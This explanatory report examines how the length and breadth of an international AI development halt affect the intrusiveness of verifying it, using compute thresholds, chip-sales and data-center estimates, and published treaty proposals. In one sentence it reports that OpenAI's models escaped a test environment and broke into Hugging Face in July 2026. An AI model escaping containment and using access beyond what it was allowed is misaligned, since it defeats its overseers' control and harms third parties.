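# How the Length and Breadth of an AI Halt Change the Intrusiveness of Enforcing It

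## What an AI halt is and what makes its enforcement intrusive

An AI halt is a binding stop on a specified kind of AI development. It may last a few months or have no end date. A halt with a fixed end date is called a pause. A halt may cover only the few largest projects or almost all advanced AI work worldwide. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and, more recently, some company heads have called for various slowdowns and halts. As of December 2026, no group of countries has agreed to a halt.

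Any halt needs verification, which means finding out whether the parties are keeping the rules. Enforcement includes verification and whatever the parties do to prevent or respond to a breach. Both require someone to monitor what others are doing. The amount and kind of monitoring depend heavily on how long the halt lasts and how much it covers.

### Training, chips and compute limits

Developers train a modern AI model by running a very large amount of text, images or other data through a network of numbers, which a program adjusts slightly after each batch to improve the output. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. Many proposals would stop training above some size but allow inference, so that existing products stay on sale. This distinction is awkward to enforce because the same chips do both jobs.

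Training runs are usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations they use. One operation, such as a multiplication, is a FLOP (floating-point operation). AI chips do vast numbers of these operations in parallel, and data centers house, power and cool the chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do at most about 10^15 FLOP a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. Newer chips do more, so analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, in which a chip with two and a half times the H100's capacity counts as 2.5.

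A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take one H100 about 79,000 years. To finish it in six months, a developer would need about 160,000 H100s working together, which would draw over 200 megawatts with cooling and be hard to hide.

This physical bulk is a major reason most proposals regulate chips rather than code, which anyone can copy across a border in seconds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives several more reasons. Frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) require computing power, and the amount used to train them roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Governments can withhold chips but not an algorithm that has already spread. Chips are also easy to count, and few firms make or own the best ones. TSMC alone manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips. Examining a model's inner workings would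 be more direct, but the Board judges that current techniques for doing so cannot reliably prove anything to another party.

Chips are still only a proxy for what models can do, which is what people worry about. A compute limit, meaning an amount of computing above which an activity is banned or monitored, becomes outdated as training methods improve. The Board points out that developers can also get around a limit by renting data center capacity in another country, so even a narrow halt has to cover every place with enough chips to matter.

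### Five parts of intrusiveness

The Board expects resistance from governments and developers who see verification as overly intrusive, partly because even the location or capacity of a data center can reveal strategic information. "Intrusive" can refer to five different complaints: how many people and places inspectors watch, how much they see, how often they look, what they have the power to compel, and how long verification lasts.

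One factor in how intrusive enforcement becomes is the number of people and places it covers. A rule about training runs above 10^27 FLOP affects a few companies and their largest sites. A rule about any cluster bigger than two or three servers also affects university departments and small firms that have never thought of themselves as frontier developers. The Board describes a reporting system in which developers notify an authority before a large run and the owner of the chips checks the notice before granting access. The system would apply only to large runs at first, to spare smaller organizations.

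The information inspectors see at a single site can vary just as widely. An electricity meter shows how much power the chips draw, hour by hour. An inspector who reads the program on those chips sees trade secrets and perhaps military ones. The tamper-detecting meters the Board has in mind could report energy use remotely without revealing anything about the content of the computation, which would protect those secrets but also limit what inspectors could learn.

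How often inspectors visit changes their relationship with the staff they inspect. Staff can prepare for a yearly visit. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something closer to a continuous presence. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that outside evaluators would get offices, access badges, company laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access".

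An evaluator with a badge is in the building because the company agreed to it, and the company can take the badge back. A court order to open the server room is different because it compels the company to give access, even if the inspector walks through the same door and looks at the same screen.

A halt's duration is the easiest part of its intrusiveness to underrate. Suppose a chip engineer must report every change of employer to a government office. Under a six-month halt, this is a minor nuisance, and she may not change jobs in that time. If the halt has no end date, she must report for her whole career, and someone must keep, protect and act on her file throughout.

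There is no obvious way to combine these parts into one score. Daily access to six companies and a yearly check on ten thousand server owners are both intrusive, and which is worse depends on whether one worries more about trade secrets or personal privacy. Increasing one part can also reduce another, since an inspector who sees more at each visit may not need to visit as often.

### Two reference cases

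Two cases illustrate the comparison. In one, the few countries that can carry out the very largest training runs bar new ones for six months. The other is open-ended and follows a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

| | Six-month case | Open-ended case |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six months | No end date |
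| Territory | The few countries able to do the largest runs | Worldwide |
| Compute limit | No new training run above 10^27 FLOP | Far lower: 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft, with monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| AI research | Continues | Restrictions on some of it |
| How it ends | By itself, on a known date | By a decision that the danger has passed |

The two halts differ in both length and breadth, so comparing only these two cannot show which difference makes enforcement more intrusive. Adding two variants, the 10^27 limit kept for many years and the 10^24 limit kept for six months, helps separate the effects.

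### From open letters to a voluntary accord

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, and the major labs did not pause.

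Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied within days in *Time* magazine that six months was far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He was also much blunter than the signers about the means, proposing to track every AI chip sold, lower the compute ceiling over the years as training methods improve, and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He saw early on that a halt without an end date has to tighten its limits over time.

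In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The proposed halt would last until those conditions are met rather than until a set date, and it includes no compute limit.

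In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, because the world lacks them, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They wanted the option of a pause, though Peter Wildeford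 of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Six weeks later the tone was different. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed in social media posts the same day. They endorsed a slower pace, which is much less than a stop. ABC News reported that Amodei also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He considered a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible, followed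 by testing models before release and then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

On 29 September, President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). None of these steps limits training. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which puts it at the bottom of the scale of compulsion, and he promised the same day that the government would not limit AI development. The signatories left room for turning the steps into law later.

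A halt on the largest runs can work only if both the United States and China take part, and their talks have produced less than the companies' statements might suggest. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump said days later that he had not wanted to do much with China, "because we're leading".

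Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Another meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The two countries entered December 2026 with a dialogue, a hotline and a shared principle on military AI, but they had announced no joint limit on training and no right to inspect each other's data centers. The measure closest to the controls a halt would need came from their rivalry. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese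 access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers.

### Steady growth or jumps

Enforcement may become more intrusive steadily as a halt gets longer and broader, or it may do so in jumps. If the increase is steady, a slightly longer or broader halt is only slightly more intrusive to enforce, and governments can choose whatever length and breadth their publics will tolerate. If it comes in jumps, then at certain points one method of enforcement stops working and a harsher one has to replace it, so two halts with similar terms could be very different to live under.

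Simple arithmetic suggests that intrusiveness grows steadily as a halt gets longer or broader. The smallest cluster that can break a compute limit shrinks in proportion to the time available. A violator needs about 160,000 H100s to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in six months, but only about 16,000 to complete it in five years. In practice, few developers would let a single run go on for years, since better chips and methods would overtake it. Broadening the halt by lowering the limit also shrinks the cluster. At 10^24 FLOP, the six-month figure falls to about 160 H100s, or twenty ordinary servers. A sudden jump in intrusiveness would have to come from the methods of inspection, for example if inspectors can detect 16,000 chips from outside but not 160.

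Proposals for the United States alone give an early hint of such a jump. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, to last until rules exist under which training can resume. They consider the pause relatively simple to enforce: the government could, for instance, require companies to spend all their computing on inference for outside customers. One set of rules for resuming training would reserve perhaps 70% of computing for outside customers and 25% for safety work done in the open, and auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the split. Their preferred regime sets a maximum level of risk, which requires auditors to be able to tell when a model is helping to automate AI research. Somewhere in this progression, auditors move from checking what the chips are used for to examining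 what people ask the models to do.

Enforcing an AI halt becomes more intrusive when training is allowed to restart under conditions, not simply because time passes. A total ban could in principle be enforced as crudely in its second year as in its second month, if companies and voters tolerated it. A longer halt seems to make enforcement more intrusive indirectly, by building pressure for exemptions that only close inspection can police.

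A longer halt might eventually become less intrusive to enforce, if devices that reveal less can replace some human inspectors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that sophisticated verification built into the chips would take a few years to develop and install widely enough, so a six-month pause would end long before then. Even in a longer halt, the technology may never be good enough for rival states to rely on. Some experts think it could be developed in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

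The crossed variants separate the effects of length and breadth. A six-month halt with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would require inspectors to search the world for small clusters, then discard the list when the halt ended. A halt of many years with a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would at first require monitoring only a few large, well-known sites, but it might have to cover more once better methods let smaller runs reach the same capability.

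## Setting the length and breadth of a halt

Whoever drafts a halt has to define its length and breadth in terms that governments can sign and inspectors can check. The breadth depends partly on the length, because a long halt has to include more countries and cover smaller clusters than a short one.

### How long the halt lasts

A drafter can end the halt on a fixed date, give it a term that lapses unless the parties renew it, or keep it in force until certain conditions hold. If the parties cannot agree, a halt with a fixed date or renewable term expires and training resumes, while a halt tied to conditions continues.

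A fixed date is probably the easiest to negotiate, because each government knows the most it would give up. But the danger may end before or after that date. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft that the open-ended case is based on, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. They still think it might be too short, because nobody knows how long it will take to make very capable AI reliably do what people intend. They prefer an agreement that can last for decades but that leaders can end early. In *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and colleagues instead set a period of 20 years, during which their measures should keep anyone from developing superintelligence.

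If the halt ends when certain conditions are met, somebody has to judge whether they have been. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that its methods work, but an inspector cannot measure either of these. In the worked example in the *Appendixes* to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the pause first depends on what other countries do, which is easier to observe. The US government asks companies to stop new runs above 10^27 FLOP and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they do not take similar steps. Once an international agreement exists, the ban lasts until its members agree to lift it.

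A halt with no end date can still let members withdraw. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement, members would review the terms every three years and could leave with 12 months' notice.

### What the halt covers

Pre-training builds a model from scratch, and post-training develops it further, for instance by having it practice solving problems. If a halt bars only new pre-training runs, companies can use the same chips to improve the models they already have. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of many of these models, and a treaty cannot undo that. The MIRI draft therefore lets people keep using old models but limits further training of them to 10^23 FLOP.

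The counting rule matters almost as much as the limit. Suppose a company used 8 × 10^26 FLOP to pre-train a model before the halt and wants to use another 3 × 10^26 on post-training. If each run counts separately, both stay under 10^27. Keep the Future Human's accounting method adds up all the computing that led to the model, so the total is 1.1 × 10^27 and the second run is illegal. A small model's total also includes the training of any larger model whose output it learned from, which closes an obvious way around the limit. This method makes inspection harder, though, because inspectors need each model's history as well as a record of recent chip use.

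Whether a halt has to cover inference depends partly on when it starts. Scher and colleagues would leave existing models running because they assume that none of them can cause a catastrophe through use alone. If, before the halt begins, developers train a model that can, governments will have to control its use too, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive. Their draft, which also restricts some research, allows exemptions for safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, in some cases above the main limit, as long as the monitoring body oversees the run.

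The definition of a cluster determines which chip owners the halt covers. In the MIRI draft, chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a job together. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a monitored facility. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed that limit. Ordinary internet connections are slower than 25 gigabits a second, so a city's home computers do not become a cluster by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university lab.

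A longer halt needs more countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these 2025 estimates, the two countries could hold a six-month halt by themselves, but a halt of five or ten years would need nearly every country. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which it accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

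### Limits in published proposals

Ideally a halt would limit what models can do, but developers can measure a model's abilities only after training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* warns that the model may be impossible to contain by then. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests miss the failures nobody thought to test for. Both therefore settle for limiting computing, which inspectors can check in advance.

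*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four give numerical limits.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed, reported or monitored above | Limits on processing speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents monitored |
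| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Banned above 10^19 FLOP a second, licensed above 10^17 |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Banned above 10^20 FLOP a second, licensed above 10^18 |

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, mostly because the proposals have different aims. Aguirre chose 10^27 because it was more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote. His cap is meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a cap would have to be quite low to stop AI that could merely disrupt society, and he would handle such AI through licensing and legal liability instead.

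MIRI deliberately set its ban at 10^24 FLOP, below the level of the leading models. A run of that size costs around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in early 2025, took about four times as much computing. MIRI argues that nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take, and that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead should brake. Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP, which is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by mistake. The monitoring body could also watch runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see whether training methods are improving despite the rules. MIRI gave little weight to how easy the limits are to enforce, and it admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably.

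An earlier treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also started its moratorium at 10^24 FLOP and regulated training from 10^21. Existing laws are much looser. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 does so from 10^26, but neither bans training at those levels.

The 10^25 figure from Al Ramiah and colleagues is less firm than the table suggests. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists it as a ban, but the earlier paper gives it as an example of an initial ceiling, above which developers would face "higher scrutiny". Al Ramiah and colleagues want a temporary stop to training that could produce uncontrollably powerful AI.

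A cap on processing speed limits computation per second rather than the total used in training. Aguirre's cap applies to finished models and limits the computation a system can use to produce its output to 10^20 FLOP a second, the full output of about 100,000 H100s. On training hardware, a speed cap limits how fast anyone can complete a prohibited training run. A cluster running continuously at 10^19 FLOP a second would need more than three years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP.

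### From a limit to a number of chips

To find out which sites could break a limit, divide it by what one chip can do in the time available:

chips needed = FLOP limit ÷ (speed per chip × utilization × time)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that real training achieves. At 40% utilization, an H100 with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP a second does 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. Six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds, so one chip does about 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. Doing 10^27 FLOP in six months therefore takes about 159,000 chips, and doing 10^24 FLOP takes about 159.

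| Limit | Six months | One year | Five years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 159,000 chips | 79,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,590 | 790 | 160 | 40 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 159 | 79 | 16 | 4 |

Sixteen H100s can perform a tenth of 10^24 FLOP in a six-month halt and all of it in a five-year one. So even if technology does not improve, inspectors can ignore a cluster of that size in the shorter halt but not in the longer one. Over the 20 years that Miotti and colleagues have in mind, about 4,000 chips could reach even the generous limit of 10^27 FLOP.

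A halt with no end date gives the drafter no fixed duration for calculating a chip limit. Given unlimited time, even a single H100 would break the 10^24 FLOP limit, after 79 years. The drafter has to decide instead how long a secret run could continue before someone noticed. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which "would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected". The case for the 16-chip figure depends heavily on this uncertain chance of detection.

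MIRI's estimate is two years, compared with five in the table, because Scher and colleagues assume that the violator reaches 50% utilization and trains with less precise numbers, which doubles an H100's speed. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, but the resulting times differ by a factor of 2.5. Other simplifications make cheating look easier than it is. Under the formula, the run starts on the first day of the halt and never fails, with no trial runs beforehand. The formula also leaves out memory, although 16 H100s don't have enough to train a frontier-size model.

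A 16-chip cluster would need about 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as critics of the 16-chip figure have pointed out. But MIRI's limit is 500 times lower than the compute used in those runs. Someone who believes that models of the 2025 size are still safe can accept much larger unmonitored clusters, so far fewer people would have to open their server rooms.

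### Limits based on breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from what the halt permits to something dangerous. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited centrifuges and enriched uranium to keep Iran at least a year away from having the material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. A proposal that appeared shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 would set the limits of an AI halt in the same way.

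The proposed target is a breakout time of two to three years, measured to the point where AI can improve itself without human help or can help someone create and release a deadly new virus. The permitted level has to be well short of that point because today's models help to build their successors, so progress may speed up near the end. A model 80% of the way there might be harmless but leave very little warning. The long target also allows for error. Governments could probably still act if an estimate of three years turned out to be one, but they might not be able to if an estimate of one year turned out to be four months.

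Drafters could loosen one restriction and tighten another. A halt that permits a stronger model might have the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model but twice as many chips per owner. Governments could also order companies to destroy the weights of their newest models. A violator would then have to start from a weaker model, though it could still use the best models whose weights are already public.

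Nobody can measure AI breakout time well. In Iran, inspectors could weigh the uranium, count the centrifuges and calculate how much work remained, but for AI the amount of work is unknown. Researchers have formulas that relate computing to performance, but MIRI points out that these assume fixed methods and data and predict a statistical score that is hard to translate into real abilities.

The cuts this rule requires therefore depend almost entirely on how far away governments think fully self-improving AI is. The September proposal puts it one to two years away at the current pace. If that is right, a freeze at today's level would miss the target unless governments also cut access to chips or destroyed some models. A government that thought the danger was ten years away could apply the same rule and conclude that it need not cut anything, and no measurement could settle the disagreement.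 Breakout time can help a drafter decide how much margin to leave, but the treaty still needs a limit in FLOP or chips that inspectors can count.

Breakout time is easier to estimate when the obstacle is physical. Scher and colleagues suggest that if governments decommissioned existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would make it much easier for others to intervene. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI, and accepted a shorter warning time.

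## Counting the chips and data centers to be tracked

Inspectors who know that 160,000 H100s could break a limit still have to find out how many sites have that many chips and who owns them. No government or company has a complete list of the world's AI chips. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that uses sales to estimate the number of chips, and permits, company documents and satellite images to estimate the number of large data centers. The data centers it has found so far account for less than half of the chips it estimates exist.

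### How many AI chips there are

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold worldwide through the end of 2025 had the combined capacity of 20.2 million Nvidia H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cited this estimate in July 2026 as 20.2 million AI chips, but the number of physical chips is different because chips vary in capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google. Together they have the capacity of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Nvidia's older A100 counts as roughly a third of an H100.

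A monitoring body would need to know both a site's computing capacity and its number of chips. Capacity determines what the site could train, but an inspector verifying a delivery has to count boxes and check serial numbers.

Chipmakers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their revenue. For Nvidia, it splits quarterly AI chip revenue among the models on sale and divides each share by an estimated price. Epoch's *Methodology* for chip sales compares the results with Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.5 million. For Google's chips, Epoch uses Broadcom's revenue and an estimate of what each chip costs to make. For Huawei's, it uses figures from outside analysts.

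These estimates are good enough to plan with but too rough to serve as an inventory. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an uncertainty range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Even a 10% error in the world total would be 2 million H100-equivalents, enough for a dozen clusters that could each complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in six months. A monitoring body would need the manufacturers' shipping records to draw up an inventory.

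The total is also out of date. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed a little. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. In November it estimated that total capacity had grown 2.6 times in one year. If that rate holds for all of 2026, the total sold will rise from 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 52 million at the end of 2026.

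Chips take a few months to go from the factory to a working data center. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. At the same growth rate, about 38 million would be running in early December 2026.

### Who owns them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company. Epoch assigned another 1.12 million to China as a group and the remaining 3.36 million to "other" owners, a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

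Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines its China figure as chips sold to companies based in China, wherever those companies put them. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese companies rent in other countries. An American negotiator estimating how much computing China could use for a secret training run would therefore have to look beyond the 1.12 million.

Companies also often use chips they don't own. When OpenAI or Anthropic rents computing from a cloud company, Epoch counts the chips as the cloud company's. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, so monitoring only those three companies during a halt would probably miss more than three quarters of the capacity. Monitoring the five largest owners would cover most of it, including many of the chips the three companies rent.

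### From chips to buildings

A list of owners does not tell inspectors where to go. Epoch's separate catalogue of AI data centers does, at least for the largest ones. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and earlier databases, then look for building permits and buy satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the catalogue explains how they get from a photograph to a number of chips. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building gives a rough idea of the power used inside:

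power for computing = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ overhead

number of chips = power for computing ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. They used a model to estimate a cooling capacity of about 210 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. In general, Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. Its chip counts are less certain, because the researchers often have to infer which chip a company installed from what it was buying at the time.

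Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites Epoch AI had identified housed only 15% of the world's AI chips, a figure probably based on an early version of Epoch's catalogue. Epoch put that share at 26% for the end of March 2026. Its *AI data centers* gives 44% for September, with 86 sites, and the share had reached 46% by 3 December. The catalogue now lists 99 sites.

The low coverage mostly comes from how Epoch chose its sites and is not evidence that anyone is hiding chips. Epoch started with the largest sites and mostly left out those that opened before 2024. It misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which together may hold many chips. Permit documents are easier to get in the United States than in most countries, and only three of the 86 sites in the September catalogue were Chinese, as Globaia's *The Build-out* points out. Some buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard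 data centers, for example, have no obvious cooling fans outside, though one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

The catalogue offers a rough check on the world total. Its 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. The five largest average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and at that rate the 99 sites would have about 17 million H100-equivalents together. If this is 46% of the total, about 37 million are running worldwide, close to the 38 million that the growth rate implies. But the two figures are not independent, because Epoch works out its coverage from its own sales estimates. Its 90% range for coverage is 30% to 79%, so the true total could be from 22 million to 57 million.

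### How many sites each limit covers

The largest sites are few enough to check individually. Epoch's data for June 2026 include 25 sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. Ten companies run them, and 23 are in the United States, one is in China and one is in Malaysia. If later openings kept to the schedule Epoch gave in June, there would be about 34 by December, including one in the United Arab Emirates. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch puts at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, would also have roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even a halt on only the largest runs therefore has to include Malaysia and the Emirates as well as the United States and China, since both would have sites big enough to break it.

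A drafter could halve the cutoff from 160,000 H100-equivalents to 80,000 and add only eleven sites. In June, 18 sites met the higher cutoff and 29 met the lower one. The lower cutoff seems worth the small amount of extra tracking because Epoch believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which roughly double an H100's speed, so 80,000 H100s could complete the six-month run. Companies can also link several campuses into one cluster, though they rarely do so today.

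For smaller sites, the only worldwide counts in Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These figures are old. They include data centers without AI chips, such as those that run banks' payment systems or store people's photos, but probably leave out many company-owned and Chinese sites.

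Since then, companies have built much larger AI data centers. Nearly all of Epoch's 99 sites opened in 2024 or later, so few of them can be in the 2023 count. Together, the 99 sites can draw 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest AI data center now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents, up from about 80,000 at the largest in August 2024.

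Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent. This is still a fair rule, since the five largest sites in Epoch's data use between 0.8 and 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. But more efficient chips will let the same computing capacity fit into a smaller building.

| Site size, at least | Power draw | Estimated number of sites | Share of AI capacity covered | Main uncertainty |
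|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents (**six-month case**) | 100 MW | 25 known in June 2026; about 34 by December if openings were on time | At least a quarter, perhaps half | Large sites missing from Epoch's catalogue, especially in China |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 of all kinds in 2023, plus most of Epoch's 99 AI sites | Probably over 70% | How many of the older sites have AI chips |
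| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1,325 to 30,000 of all kinds in 2023, perhaps about 3,400 | Probably over 80% | No direct count at this size |
| 100 | 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 of all kinds in 2023 | Nearly all | Server rooms that nobody lists as data centers |
| 16 (**open-ended case**) | Under 25 kW | No count; possibly 200,000 or more | All but the smallest clusters | Who owns chips at this size |

Several of these numbers are informed guesses. Nobody has counted the sites above one megawatt, so Koopmanschap and Barten give only a range between the counts for larger and smaller sites. The figure of 3,400 assumes that lowering the threshold from 10 megawatts to 1 multiplies the number of sites by the same factor as lowering it from 1 to 0.1. The share for 10,000 assumes that the five largest owners keep nearly all their chips in sites at least that big, and the share for 1,000 assumes much the same of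 the other named companies and of Chinese owners. The bottom row is the weakest estimate. At the end of 2025, the "other" owners' 3.36 million H100-equivalents would have made 210,000 clusters of 16. Many of those owners have larger clusters, which would lower the number, but their capacity has grown since then, which would raise it.

The sales figures put a ceiling on the number of AI sites. If Epoch's 99 sites have 17 million of the roughly 37 million H100-equivalents now running, the other 20 million could fill at most 2,000 sites with 10,000 each, 20,000 sites with 1,000 each, or 1.25 million clusters of 16. The real numbers must be much lower, since many of the chips missing from Epoch's catalogue are surely in large buildings. Even so, going from the six-month case to the open-ended one probably multiplies the number of places to track by several thousand.

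Most of that increase comes from the lower limit. Even for a six-month halt, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require a list of tens of thousands of sites, most of them without AI chips, and compiling that list might well take longer than the halt itself. With the limit of 10^27 FLOP, a halt of five to twenty years would put hundreds or a few thousand sites on the list, far more than 34 but still few enough for a large agency to work through.

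### Who a lower limit brings in

Below about 1,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors deal with different kinds of owners. Large cloud companies have compliance departments and already report to several regulators. The "other" owners probably include small cloud firms, universities, hospitals and start-ups, many of which bought a few servers and never had a reason to tell anyone. Some may not know they own enough chips to be tracked.

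Older chips are a bigger problem at this level than the world total suggests. Epoch's figures for Nvidia start in 2022, although the A100 went on sale in 2020, and its figures for most other makers start in 2024. The missing chips hardly affect total capacity, because most of it comes from chips made in the last two years, but they could considerably increase the number of places to track. About 50 A100s have the computing power of 16 H100s, and secondhand servers tend to end up with the small owners who are hardest to find. Old chips also lack the built-in security features that might let a monitoring body check them remotely.

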